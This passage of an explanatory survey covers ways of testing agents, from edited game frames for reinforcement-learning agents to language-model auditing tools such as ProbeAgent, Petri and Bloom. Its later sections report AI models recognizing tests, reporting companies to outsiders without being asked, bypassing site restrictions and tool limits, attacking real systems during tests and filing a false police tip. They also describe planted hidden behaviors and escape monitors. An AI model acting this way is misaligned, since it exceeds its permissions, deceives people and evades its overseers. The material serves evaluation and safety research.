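Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) use a simpler design in *GANterfactual-RL*. They group recorded frames by the action the agent took, such as going left or going right. Editing a frame then means moving it from one group to another, which is the same kind of problem as turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra. Image researchers already had good methods for this. The paper uses one called StarGAN, which can translate between many groups with a single generator.

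The generator receives a frame and a requested action and draws a new frame. Training pushes it toward three goals:

- The new frame should look real. A discriminator learns to tell generated frames from recorded ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
- The new frame should belong to the requested group. The discriminator also learns to predict which action the agent would take in a frame, and the generator tries to get it to predict a′.
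- Translating the new frame back to the original action should restore the original frame. This discourages the generator from changing things that have nothing to do with the action.

The method needs only recordings of frames and actions, while Olson and colleagues' method needs access to the agent's internal activity. But the recordings have to be cleaned first, so Huber and colleagues removed duplicate frames and evened out the number of frames per action. When they skipped this for one agent, the share of edits that worked fell from 59% to 45%.

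They compare the two methods on three measures:

- Validity is the share of edited frames in which the agent really does choose the requested action.
- Proximity is 1 minus the average change in a pixel value, divided by the largest possible change of 255.
- Sparsity is the share of pixel values that stay exactly the same.

If an edit changes 4% of the pixel values by 100 each, its sparsity is 0.96 and its proximity is 1 − 0.04 × 100/255, or about 0.98. Higher is better for all three measures.

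| Agent | Validity: Olson and colleagues | Validity: GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity: Olson and colleagues | Sparsity: GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Space Invaders, can't see its ship | 17% | 53% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, default reward | 28% | 59% | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% | 0.32 | 0.70 |
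| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 20% | 46% | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Proximity was above 0.99 for both methods and every agent, so it hardly distinguishes the methods. GANterfactual-RL is clearly better on validity, but about half of its edits still fail for four of the five agents. This is probably because the generator is trained against the discriminator's imitation of the agent, not the agent itself.

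### Telling three Ms. Pac-Man agents apart

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the edits help people understand an agent's strategy, which is harder than spotting an object the agent can't see. The three Ms. Pac-Man agents in the table have different goals. One uses the game's default reward, which gives the most points for eating blue ghosts. Of the other two, one mainly seeks power pills and the other mainly avoids ghosts.

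Participants saw five frames per agent, selected with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They got one point per agent if they chose the right object and no wrong ones. One group saw only the frames, while the other two could also move a slider under each frame to turn it into an edited version. After exclusions, 81 people remained.

| Group | People | Mean understanding score (out of 3) |
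|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 30 | 0.80 |
| With Olson and colleagues' edits | 28 | 1.18 |
| With GANterfactual-RL edits | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than each of the others. The group shown Olson and colleagues' edits scored 1.18, compared with 0.80 for the group shown no edits. Huber and colleagues had predicted the opposite, so their one-sided test couldn't show whether this improvement was real.

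The exclusions may have exaggerated the benefit. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group but none from the group without edits. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the edits, which could only apply to people who had them. If these people were also less careful in general, removing them would raise the average score of the groups with edits. This seems unlikely to explain a doubling of the score, but the true effect could be smaller.

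Understanding the strategies better didn't help people choose between the agents. When Huber and colleagues asked people which of two agents should play to score more points or survive longer, the three groups did about equally well. The researchers suggest that people also need to know the game. For instance, an aggressive agent can score a lot by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. Likewise, a reviewer may understand that the delivery robot always takes the shortest route but not know whether that's a good idea in a busy hospital.

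The edits didn't make people more satisfied either. On a five-point satisfaction scale, the group with Olson and colleagues' edits averaged 3.20, significantly lower than the 3.77 of the group with no edits. The GANterfactual-RL group was no more satisfied than either of the others, even though it understood the agents best. Some participants complained about visual glitches in the edited frames.

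### How invalid edits exposed a real flaw

The low validity of Olson and colleagues' edits is puzzling because those edits helped 90% of people find the flawed agent. Space Invaders has six actions, so if a picture were drawn without regard to the requested action, the agent's action would match a randomly chosen request about 17% of the time. The edits did essentially no better than chance by this measure. If the same rate applied to the frames in the user study, only about two of the ten edits for each agent were true examples of the agent acting differently.

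The measure may be somewhat unfair. The agents normally see the last four frames, which show how things are moving, but Huber and colleagues showed them one edited frame repeated four times. It would help to know how often the agent keeps its original action when it sees an unedited frame repeated four times. But GANterfactual-RL reached 53% and 70% under the same conditions, so repeating the frame can't fully explain the results. Olson is also a coauthor of the later paper, which makes it less likely that the comparison misused his method.

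Huber and colleagues offer two reasons for the low validity. First, Olson and colleagues' search changes the agent's action only in the compressed code, and the training doesn't test how the agent responds to the finished picture. Second, the training focuses mostly on separating what depends on the agent's action from what doesn't.

That separation probably helped people find the flaw. Because the flawed agent couldn't see its ship, the ship's position gave the discriminator little information about what the agent would do. The encoder could therefore keep the position in its 16 numbers, and the generator redrew the ship in the same place whatever action it was given. Enemies and bullets did affect the agent's choices, so the generator moved those. People who saw ten frames in which everything but the ship changed could correctly conclude that the agent ignored the ship, even if most of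 the frames misrepresented what the agent would do.

A successful user study doesn't prove that each explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the agent correctly. Suppose an edited frame indicates that the normal agent would move right if a certain enemy disappeared. If the edit is invalid, the agent would do something else in that frame, and a reviewer who relied on the edit would predict its behavior wrongly. The edits would also be much less useful for finding a flaw in how the agent responds to something it can see, such as moving toward a bullet instead of away from it.

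An easy improvement would be to show each edited frame to the agent and discard those that don't change its action as requested. At 18% validity, each usable edit would take between five and six attempts on average.

Even a valid edit can change things that don't matter, because both methods learn what tends to accompany an action. Suppose the delivery robot turns left at the elevator, and a potted plant always stands next to it. When asked for a scene in which the robot turns left, the generator may well add both the elevator and the plant. The robot would turn left in that scene, so the edit is valid, but a reviewer might conclude that the robot responds to plants. To check whether it does, someone has to add the plant without the elevator.

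### Editing the game instead of the picture

A simulator stores the positions of the player, enemies and other objects as variables, so a program can change one at a time and let the simulator draw the picture. The game can then continue from the edited state, so the reviewer sees what the agent does over hundreds of steps instead of a single action.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, edited states in Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by moving along line segments and loses by touching an enemy. They built a version with editable variables and filled in one of the 88 segments before the game began. This should make the game slightly easier, because the player has one fewer segment to cover, but a fully trained agent earned only about a tenth of its usual reward. With up to four segments filled in,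 or with the player starting in a different place, the agent mostly stood still and often failed to complete a single segment.

They also checked that the edited games were reasonable tests by training new agents on them. Agents trained with filled segments earned 77% of the usual reward, and agents trained with random starting positions earned 90%, so the original agent could have done much better on these edits. The check failed when enemies were removed. Even an agent trained on that edit earned only 14%, so poor results there are hard to interpret.

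The agent also overestimated how well it would do in the edited games, so a search for states that it rates as hopeless would probably have missed these failures.

None of these edited states can occur in the normal game, which always begins with the same empty board. Witty and colleagues chose them because an agent can't have memorized how to play from a state it could never have seen. A state that's unreachable in training may still be common later, like the delivery robot's hallways after the cleaners have moved the furniture. If a state can never arise at all, a reviewer may not care how the agent acts in it.

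Atrey, Clary and Jensen (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019) use simulator edits to check explanations based on saliency maps. They found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that relied on such maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They tested the popular idea that agents playing Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. The map highlights the tunnel, but when they shifted the whole wall sideways, the highlighting didn't follow the tunnel consistently, so the agent probably hasn't learned to recognize tunnels in general.

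In Amidar, the maps highlighted the score display. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed number, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps or replacing it with random values. A human player could ignore this, but the agent's performance changed, usually because it died early. This showed that the agent's play depends on the displayed score. The maps looked almost the same after the edits and gave little idea of how much harm changing the score would do.

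Simulator edits can also change more than intended. For instance, moving the player changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, because it's like pressing several buttons with one thick finger. If the agent then acts differently, the reviewer can't tell which change was responsible.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) presents a tool that edits the memory of Atari games while they run. It includes more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most variations make a game simpler, so a person should do at least as well as before. An agent that does worse on a simpler version has probably learned a shortcut that works only in the original game.

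People usually choose simulator edits in advance instead of searching for the smallest one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes an interface by Druce and colleagues that shows several preset changes to the same state, such as the player in different positions, along with the agent's response. This is easy to understand, but reviewers will discover that the agent reads the score display only if someone thinks to change it. In a small game, a program could try every edit of a given kind. For example, filling each of Amidar's 88 segments in turn would take only 88 runs.

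### Edits that the agent can reach

Two states can look alike and still be far apart. The delivery robot may be 20 centimeters from a parcel on the other side of a glass wall but need 40 moves to get around it. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore measure the size of an edit by the number of actions it takes to get there. Their program tries sequences of actions from the original state and builds a tree of the states they lead to. It looks for a sequence that

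- is short,
- consists of actions the agent would probably choose itself, and
- reliably leads to a state in which the agent chooses a′, even if the environment is partly random.

They tested this on a five-by-five grid in which the agent has to shoot a dragon and can chop down trees or walls in its way. All RACCER's edits were valid and obeyed the rules of the game, compared with 58% and 76% for GANterfactual-RL, which sometimes added or removed trees. But RACCER found an edit for only about 75% of requests. In most of the other cases, a well-trained agent would never take the requested action.

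In a study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's edits predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the study had no control group that saw no edits, so it doesn't show how much either method helped. When asked to choose between a cheap agent and a fast one, 53% of the RACCER group and 59% of the GANterfactual-RL group chose correctly, where guessing would give 50%. As in Huber and colleagues' study, better understanding didn't lead to better choices.

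*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applies these methods to an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing system. It adds two faster versions of RACCER that use evolutionary search. RACCER-Advance searches for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind searches for past actions that would have done so. An edit counts as possible if, for example, no station holds more bicycles than it has room for.

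| Method | Possible states | Features changed | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | under 1 millisecond, after more than half a day of training |
| RACCER | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

A state in this system consists of 38 numbers, so even RACCER's edits changed about 12 of them. All 12 changes are possible together, but a reviewer would struggle to tell which ones affected the agent's decision. Changing many numbers at once is hard to avoid when the program can only change a state by letting time pass, because demand and other conditions change too. A simulator edit can change a single number but may produce an impossible state. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test the edits on people.

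### Edited actions and expected scenes

A reviewer may also want to know what the agent should have done differently in the situation it actually faced. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, keep the starting state and edit the agent's actions instead. One of their agents controls insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. Given an hour of doses, the method looks for a similar series that would have kept blood sugar closer to the target range. It measures the difference between the two series as

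D = the sum of |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ) over all time steps t,

where aₜ is the original dose, a′ₜ is the new one, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If δ is 0.01, raising a dose from 0.10 to 0.12 units adds 0.18 to D, while raising one from 0 to 0.02 adds 2. The formula therefore favors adjusting existing doses over adding new ones, which may or may not be what a doctor would prefer.

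The method trains a new policy to earn a high reward while keeping D low. In a separate test with a simulated lunar lander, it found a better series of actions for about 81% of recorded stretches, compared with 61% for rerunning the original policy. Users can also hold some actions fixed, such as a prescribed dose when blood sugar is low. Dong and colleagues didn't run a user study, and the results show how the agent could have done better without explaining why it didn't.

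*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from the action the user wanted the agent to take. A world model predicts what would have happened after that action. A second model, trained on the same recordings in reverse order, then works backward to a scene in which the agent would have taken that action.

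The researchers tested this on 70 people with an agent that makes coffee in a simple video game. They changed the game in four ways, such as moving or removing an object, and participants had to work out what had changed. Everyone saw a video of the agent and four snapshots, and about half also saw the generated scene for each snapshot. People with the generated scenes were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others and about 6% for random guessing. When the missing object wasn't essential to the recipe, accuracy was 27% with the generated scenes and 3% without them.

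These are large improvements, but the experiment was unusually easy for the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agent on a kitchen that never changed, so the generated scenes probably looked much like that kitchen. People could have found the answer by comparing two pictures, without learning much about how the agent makes decisions. Those who saw the generated scenes also reported more trust in the system, even though they had just watched the agent struggle with all four tasks.

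## Testing language-model agents with constructed tasks

A language-model agent combines a language model with a harness, the program that keeps track of the conversation, runs the tools the model calls, and determines when the run ends. These agents edit code, browse websites and handle files. A scenario consists mainly of written instructions, the tools the agent may use, its starting files, and a checker that tests whether the result is acceptable.

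For example, the instructions might be to add up last month's sales by region and save the totals in report.csv. The agent gets a command line and a file listing 5,000 sales. The checker is a short program that compares the totals in report.csv with the correct ones.

### Why another model writes the tests

When a search moves an obstacle by a centimeter, a robot's path often changes only a little. Office tasks have no comparable measure of a small change, because replacing a single word can have very different effects. Changing "region" to "area" probably makes no difference, but changing "save the totals" to "show the totals" means the agent no longer needs to create a file, so the original checker would fail an agent that followed the new instruction correctly.

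A program can edit a single prompt piece by piece, as BayesPrompt does, but the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, so Li and colleagues train models to propose them. In a whole task, the instructions, files and checker have to change together, and nearly all random edits would break something. A language model can write a new task with a matching checker and files, so searching mostly means telling it what kind of task to write next. However, it can get any of these parts wrong, and a broken task can look just like a failure by the agent.

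### Building a task that works

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds such tasks, tests explanations of the agent's failures, and groups similar failures. The system starts from a benchmark task that the agent has already failed once. A language model then changes the task's setting or practical demands but keeps the question and the required result.

Before the agent sees the new task, ProbeAgent runs two trials to check that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. In the sales example, the second trial would catch a task whose starting files already included a finished report.csv.

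These trials miss many problems. Suppose the checker only looks for a file called report.csv, without opening it. The reference solution passes and doing nothing fails, as they should, but an agent could also pass by saving an empty file. So another model reads the instructions and the checker, looking for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers. This model can't repair the task, but it can send the task back to the builder.

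In 1,451 rounds of building, the two trials rejected 349 versions, and the reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed both trials. These were some of its most important findings, and one round could have several:

| Problem | Rounds |
|---|---|
| The agent could pass by taking a shortcut | 565 |
| The checker didn't test the requested result | 323 |
| The checker required something the instructions didn't mention | 255 |
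| The instructions left out a rule needed to solve the task | 220 |
| The environment gave away the solution | 51 |

Some faulty tasks got through anyway. When the researchers examined 20 environments by hand, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format. For instance, some checkers required a particular order of fields that the instructions never specified. Reference solutions passed in all nine of the audited environments where every agent had failed, but this is weaker evidence that the tasks were fair than it may seem, because a reference solution can meet a checker's unstated requirements if its writer could see them.

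They also classified 940 failures and found that 95.0% were substantive errors and 1.9% were formatting problems. This is consistent with the hand check if ambiguous formats rarely cause failures. Still, a reviewer should read the instructions and the checker before attributing a failure to the agent.

### Repeating a failure in sibling tasks

Suppose the agent adds up the sales correctly, displays the totals and stops without saving them. A language model reads the trajectory and writes an explanation with four parts:

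- the mistake: the agent didn't save the result
- the stage: after the calculation
- the trigger: the task requires a file
- the correction: write the file before stopping

This explanation may be wrong, or it may apply only to this one task. To check, ProbeAgent builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger and change other things, such as the subject, the data or the file format. The same agent attempts each sibling, and a model judges whether it makes the same mistake. An agent that tries to save the file but gets an error message has made a different mistake from the original one, even though the file is missing in both cases.

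An explanation counts as a general behavior of the agent if ProbeAgent has tested at least three siblings and the mistake recurs in at least two-thirds of them. If it recurs in none, ProbeAgent labels it task-specific. Anything in between is weak evidence, and with fewer than three siblings the explanation stays unverified. In the sales example, the results might look like this:

| Sibling task | What happens in three attempts | Does the mistake recur? |
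|---|---|---|
| Count overdue loans in a library database and save a JSON file | Stops without saving in two attempts | Yes |
| Average the temperatures in a spreadsheet and save a new sheet | Saves the wrong average every time | No |
| Find the slowest pages in a server log and save a list | Stops without saving in one attempt | Yes |

The mistake recurs in two of the three siblings, so it meets the rule. The wrong averages are a new failure that needs its own explanation.

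One bad attempt is enough for a sibling to count, which makes the rule fairly lenient. Suppose the agent forgets to save in 30% of its attempts at any task of this kind. The chance of at least one such mistake in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance that this happens in at least two of three siblings is about 73%, so the mistake will usually count as a general behavior. If the agent forgets in 10% of its attempts, there's a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that the mistake never appears in the nine attempts, in which case ProbeAgent will wrongly label it task-specific.

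Recurrence also doesn't prove that the trigger causes the mistake, because all three siblings contain the trigger. An agent that stops too early in all kinds of tasks would also fail to save files in all three. To test the trigger, someone would have to remove it and leave the rest of the task unchanged, much as the simulator edits in Amidar changed single features of the game.

Huang and colleagues collected 239 explanations and had the budget to start testing 119 of them on siblings:

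| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings | 20 |
| Recurred in fewer | 26 |
| Never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred. Some of these mistakes may have been too rare to show up again, but the result is still a good reason not to generalize from one transcript, however convincing its explanation.

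### From single failures to descriptions

ProbeAgent then groups failures with similar causes and writes a description for each group. A description has to fit every failure in its group and exclude the most similar failures outside it. One describes agents that hand a customer over to a human and then skip the required closing steps. Another describes agents that keep planning a necessary action until the run ends.

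Groups like these are more useful than broad categories for repairing an agent. When the researchers sorted 961 failures into eight fixed categories, 264 fell under "incomplete work," but ProbeAgent's own grouping spread those 264 across 163 groups.

Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and harness in 347 environments and collected 1,244 failures. These formed 565 groups, and ProbeAgent found an acceptable description for 536 of them. But only 33 groups had sibling tests that met the two-thirds rule, and 361 contained only one failure, so most of the descriptions are of failures that happened once and may not recur.

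To check the descriptions, two annotators looked at 30 failures. For each failure, they judged the description that ProbeAgent had assigned and a similar one from another group, without knowing which was which. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the others. With only 30 failures, the true acceptance rate could be as low as about 75%.

This is good evidence that most of the descriptions fit the failures they describe, but not that reading them helps anyone predict what the agent will do next. Huang and colleagues didn't test that. Researchers could do so by giving one group of people the descriptions and another group some ordinary transcripts, then asking both whether the agent will save its file in a new task.

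The number of failures found is also a poor way to compare agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for 143 failures with the Terminus 2 harness and 37 with Claude Code, but the search chose different tasks for each and explored them to different depths. As with other adaptive searches, these counts aren't failure rates. Failures can also come from the harness rather than the model. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time in 46% of its runs with Terminus 2 but in only 12% to 13% with three other harnesses.

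### Auditors that play the user and the tools

Unlike checking whether a file exists, judging whether an agent deceived its user is more than a short program can do. Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to create test situations and judge the agent's behavior in them. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and makes up their results, while the agent under test, called the target, responds. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviors such as deception and excessive agreement with the user, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

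The auditor adapts during the conversation. It can rewind and try a different message, or write the beginning of the target's reply and let the target finish it. Both techniques make rare behavior easier to find, but a reviewer should know when the auditor has used them, because a target that continues a lie the auditor started might never have started one itself.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In one set of scenarios, the model being tested worked for a fictional company and came across evidence of wrongdoing among routine documents. Some models tried to report the wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The researchers then removed one element of the scenario at a time and found that whether models tried to report depended heavily on how much freedom the instructions gave them and on whether the company's leaders were involved.

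Some models also tried to report companies for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm. A reviewer who read only a transcript about toxic waste might have thought the agent had weighed the danger carefully.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models each used every instruction once, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judge models scored every transcript. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many of the seed instructions could bring out the behavior.

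Scenarios are hard to repeat exactly. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor invents different data and user replies in each run. If the target behaves badly in one run and well in the next, the cause could be chance or a detail that the auditor changed.

### Measuring a behavior with Bloom

Petri is meant for exploring, and a companion tool measures how often a known behavior appears. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

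1. A model reads a description of the behavior, along with any examples, and works out what to look for.
2. It writes scenarios that might bring out the behavior.
3. It runs them, playing the user and simulating the tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and another model summarizes the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score 7 or higher. People can read the transcripts in a viewer to see which kinds of scenario elicited the behavior. The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviors, including resisting shutdown and encouraging a user's delusions, with three sets of 100 runs for each combination of model and behavior.

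Gupta and colleagues tested the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing 11 judge models with the human scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores, so a judge that always scored two points higher than people would have a perfect correlation, even though it would count every transcript that people rated 5 or 6 as showing the behavior. The researchers therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus and people agreed most consistently on the low and high ones. This is encouraging, but the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviors, so there were only three or four for each.

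A judge can also give the same transcript different scores. When judges scored the same transcripts five times, the Claude models almost always repeated their scores, while GPT-5's varied a lot for some behaviors. A judge that scores consistently may still be repeating the same mistake. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to decide whether code works or a calculation is correct, because the judge may be unable to determine this. An executable checker like ProbeAgent's is better for those questions.

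They also tested Bloom on models with planted quirks, such as growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. It found a clear difference between the model with the quirk and the ordinary version in nine of ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. This test was easier than a real audit because the researchers told Bloom which quirk to look for. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier agent that probed models in hundreds of parallel conversations found seven of ten implanted behaviors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built 56 models with hidden behaviors for such tests, all trained not to admit the behavior when asked directly.

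The result of a search depends on the model that runs it. The average scores of the increasingly enthusiastic model and the ordinary one differed by about 6 points when Opus 4.1 simulated the conversations, but by only about 1 when GPT-5 ran the same scenarios. A reviewer who saw only the GPT-5 result might have concluded that the enthusiastic model had no quirk.

### Training a model to find rare responses

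Petri's auditor and Bloom's scenario writer are general-purpose models that follow instructions. Transluce, a nonprofit research organization, instead trains models called investigator agents to find prompts that produce a specified behavior. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that this training is difficult when the behavior is rare, because the investigator has very little to learn from. If a prompt leads to a harmful response once in 10,000 tries, 100 tries will nearly always produce none, so the investigator can't tell this prompt from a useless one.

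Transluce's solution is a quantity it calls the propensity bound. A separate proposal model writes responses that are likely to show the behavior, and the program calculates how likely the target would have been to write them itself. The simplest version of this idea uses an inequality:

ln P ≥ the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) over the proposed responses y.

P is the probability that the target shows the behavior. The target writes response y with probability p(y), and the proposal model writes it with probability q(y). The inequality holds if every proposed response shows the behavior.

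Suppose the target has two possible harmful responses and writes one with probability 0.00006 and the other with probability 0.00004, so P is 0.0001. If the proposal model writes each half the time, the bound is 0.000098, which is very close to P. If it writes only the first, the bound is 0.00006, which is lower but still valid. In both cases, the investigator gets a number it can improve, even though the target hasn't produced any harmful responses.

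In a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce reports that investigators trained this way wrote realistic prompts for several open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found previously unknown problems. For example, some models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts. The bound applies only to prompts that the investigator writes. It doesn't measure how often real users write similar ones, so it can't replace an estimate of the failure rate in deployment.

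### Fixed scenarios with unstated requirements

People can also test every agent on the same fixed set of scenarios. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) does this with 205 requests that each have a requirement the user doesn't mention. In one example, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. The agent should infer that it needs to keep active projects and files without a backup, and it can identify these by exploring its environment.

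A language model drafted each of these scenarios and made it harder whenever another model succeeded. People then rewrote the drafts, and two experts checked that the hidden requirement was discoverable and that most users would share it. A scenario stayed in the set only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Requiring a pass removes impossible tasks, much as MADRID keeps only positions in which another player did better.

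Each scenario is a single text file describing a phone or computer, which a language model simulates. Unlike Petri's auditor, this model has to follow written rules about what each action does, so repeated runs are easier to compare. Another model then judges the agent's actions against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent checked the backup before deleting anything.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met all the criteria in 48.3% of the scenarios. The selection removed every scenario that all the leading models could handle, so the model's failure rate on ordinary requests could be much lower. For example, if all the leading models could handle 900 of 1,000 ordinary requests, an agent that failed half of the other 100 would fail 5% overall.

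People have checked every scenario in a fixed set and can use it to compare agents fairly. But the set contains only the problems its designers selected, and developers can end up training on it. ProbeAgent and Petri can follow up on a surprising failure with new scenarios, though people usually check each one less.

### When the agent recognizes a test

An agent that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. In Bloom's four sets of scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly wrote that the situation looked like a test or seemed fake.

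Petri 2.0 includes two changes meant to make target models less likely to recognize that they are being tested. Its rewritten seed instructions include more concrete background and make opportunities for misbehavior less obvious. A new classifier also checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends it back for rewriting if it seems unrealistic. On Claude models, the rewritten instructions cut the rate of test recognition by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so if a model had mentioned a test in 40% of transcripts, a 47.3% reduction would leave about 21%.

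These figures count only the cases in which the model said it might be in a test. A model could also recognize a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has no concrete evidence yet on how much the changes reduce that. As most models mentioned tests less often, their rate of bad behavior stayed about the same. This could mean that recognizing a test had little effect on their behavior, or that they still recognized tests but didn't say so.

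Making a test more realistic can also make it less effective. After researchers made the scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts showed that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among more routine material. When an agent behaves well, reviewers should therefore check whether it noticed the opportunity.

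Some signs of a test are impossible to remove. A scenario about an agent with unusual authority and access to secrets needs both, however suspicious they look. Other signs are avoidable, such as a user who behaves strangely or tools that contradict each other. Anthropic describes an add-on to Petri 3.0, called Dish, that is meant to address these avoidable signs. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, writes in *Petri Dish* that the add-on runs the target inside the harness that its real users have, with the real system prompt and tool definitions.

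An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, the models were online. One uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

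These models' belief in the instructions may not have been the only reason they attacked real systems. When Anthropic later edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

### Keeping tests away from real websites

According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the cybersecurity incidents began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner about the internet connection. Agents can also cause problems in tests unrelated to hacking.

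Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of unintended action on real systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the actions much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

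IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, falsely claiming that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. A tester would have learned just as much from a disconnected copy of the form, because the agent would still have filled it in and tried to submit it.

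Scenario search makes this problem worse because it runs agents many times and looks for situations in which they misbehave. If an agent submits a false form in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary runs, 100,000 runs on live websites would produce about ten false submissions. A search that found this behavior would produce many more.

The cybersecurity incidents show that telling an agent it has no internet access doesn't isolate it. The block has to be in the network or the container (the closed-off part of a computer where the agent runs), so that it works whatever the agent does. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment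 and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is a sensible addition to a network or container block, but it can miss things, so it shouldn't be the only defense.

Isolation makes some tests less realistic. Petri and Bloom can avoid contact with real websites by simulating the tools, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that simulated tools can't reveal behavior that depends on real consequences. ProbeAgent's agents work with real files and programs inside containers, which is a good compromise for tasks that don't need the web. However, ProbeAgent's comparison between agents excluded some environments because they blocked the network a harness needed to install software. Testers can avoid this problem by installing everything the agent needs before they cut the connection.

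## What people learn from searched scenarios and from ordinary summaries

Researchers usually judge a scenario search by the failures it finds. Far fewer have tested whether seeing those failures helps people understand an agent better. The Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man studies tested people's understanding, but with edited frames rather than whole runs. Frost and colleagues compared clips of ordinary runs with clips from situations the agent wouldn't normally get into.

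### Clips from unfamiliar rooms

Their method makes each clip in three steps:

1. Run the agent from its usual starting place and pause it at a random moment.
2. Let a separate exploring policy control the agent for a fixed number of steps, to bring it somewhere unfamiliar.
3. Hand control back to the agent's own policy and record what it does.

Ideally, the exploring policy would lead the agent to the states it will face in use. When those states are unknown, Frost and colleagues try to cover all reachable states evenly.

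Such clips help with some changes more than others. If the delivery robot has always started in the mail room and will soon start in the lobby, clips that begin in the lobby are what the reviewer needs. If one patch of floor becomes slippery, the clips won't predict the slide, but they may show what the robot does once it ends up somewhere unfamiliar. If a new carpet changes how the wheels grip everywhere, the old clips are probably useless.

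Frost and colleagues tested the method online on the four-room grid described at the start. Each participant watched ten clips of one kind. Random and critical-state clips began in the agent's usual room, and the critical-state clips contained the moments when the policy's entropy was lowest. Explored clips began wherever the exploring policy had left the agent.

For the two tasks described earlier, participants then picked which of three videos showed the agent's true continuation in a new room and predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

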